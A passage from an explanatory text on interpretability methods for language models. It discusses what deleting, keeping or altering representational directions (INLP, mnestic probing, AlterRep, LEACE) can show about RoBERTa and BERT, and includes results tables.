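Deletion can look too harmful because it produces unfamiliar vectors, but it can also look harmless when it should not. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues tested this on a form of natural language inference where two features determine the answer. The first is the relation between two phrases, such as "apple" and the more general "fruit", and the second is whether the context allows a phrase to be replaced with a more general or a more specific one. For example, "I ate an apple" implies "I ate fruit", but "I did not eat fruit" implies "I did not eat an apple".

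They used INLP to delete these features from the final vector that a model passes to its classifier. They also deleted the two features combined, and finally the correct answer itself. For two versions of RoBERTa that did the task with about 80 percent accuracy, accuracy changed by these numbers of points:

| What INLP deleted | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | +0.06 | +0.11 |
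| Type of context | −0.09 | 0 |
| Both features combined | +0.32 | −1.67 |
| Correct answer | −1.57 | −16.53 |

The usual reasoning would imply that neither model uses the two features that determine the answer, and that the first model hardly uses its own information about the answer. Rozanova and colleagues attribute these results to how little INLP deletes. With only a few classes, it deletes few directions, and the model may hold the same information elsewhere in the vector.

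Another explanation seems more likely for the first version. After INLP deleted the correct answer, a linear probe could identify it only 41 percent of the time, yet the model's own classifier still got 78 percent right. Rozanova and colleagues describe that classifier as linear, but if it were, its accuracy would show that a linear probe could still find the answer. Either INLP's last probe trained badly, or the classifier can use nonlinear traces of the answer. The second is plausible because RoBERTa's standard classifier for such tasks includes a nonlinear layer.

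Their alternative, mnestic probing, multiplies each vector by **I** − **P** instead of **P**, which keeps only the directions that INLP would have deleted. This tests whether those directions are enough for the task, while amnesic probing tests whether the model can do the task without them. The results can differ if the information is redundant.

Rozanova and colleagues added the directions back round by round. Accuracy rose at once with the directions for the correct answer and with those for the two features combined, and nearly as fast with those for the relation between the phrases. With the directions for the type of context, it rose hardly faster than with random ones. The random baseline varied widely. As few as three random directions sometimes restored a model's original accuracy, while other draws left it far below, so they recommend comparing several draws. Mnestic probing also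 produces vectors that are even less like normal ones than those from amnesic probing.

### Objections to changing the value

Singular and plural are each other's only alternative, but with 45 part-of-speech tags, a word has 44 other tags it could change to. Reversing the components that mark a noun makes the vector less like a noun without making it like any particular alternative, and AlterRep's guarantee covers only two classes. It is also unclear what BERT should predict if "the" were turned into a verb, since grammar does not determine which verb it would be. The change is better defined for some pairs of fine-grained tags, such as singular and plural nouns, or the past tense "took" and the participle "taken".

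Changing a property can also alter other features if the directions used are faulty. In the two-feature example, only *x*₁ differed between the classes, but INLP deleted the directions (1, −0.8) and (0.8, 1). The point (2, 1) has positive scores on both, so AlterRep with α = 1 reverses both components and sends it to (−2, −1). This reverses *x*₂ too, so a model that used only *x*₂ would change its prediction. Adding the difference between the class means would instead move the point to (0, 1), leaving *x*₂ unchanged. But it would still alter any other feature whose average differs between the classes.

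Some of BERT's normal vectors also lack a definite value for a property. For example, the subject of "The sheep crossed the road" could be singular or plural, and BERT often can't determine a hidden word's part of speech. For hidden words, LEACE may therefore produce vectors closer to normal ones than the argument suggests. If LEACE disrupted BERT generally, it should also have done more harm outside the determiners, which account for most of the words lost to LEACE.

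Nonlinear methods for changing a value raise a different problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a test that swaps part of one input's representation for another's and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. The paper proves that if the experimenter may use any reversible transformation to find the part to swap, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes the test for any algorithm. In one experiment, even language models with random weights passed it perfectly. A predicted change in output is therefore convincing only if the method for finding the property is restricted, as in AlterRep and the method of Guerner and colleagues.

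### What each intervention can establish

The interventions answer different questions, and all of them leave room for correlated features:

| Intervention | What a clear effect supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the directions | The output depends on them | Confusion by unfamiliar vectors |
| Delete them in a task that needs the property | They hold the property in a form the model uses at that layer | Confusion, unless controls rule it out |
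| Keep only these directions | They are enough for the task | Random directions may be enough too |
| Change the value | They move the output as the property should | An edit that directly changes the output word |

An experimenter could both delete and change part of speech. After the 2021 deletion, BERT predicted extra nouns and verbs, which could be a sign of lost information or of confusion. Moving hidden determiners towards the average noun or the average verb should produce mostly words of that type. If both edits produced the same mixture, confusion would be the better explanation. None of the experiments described here includes this test.
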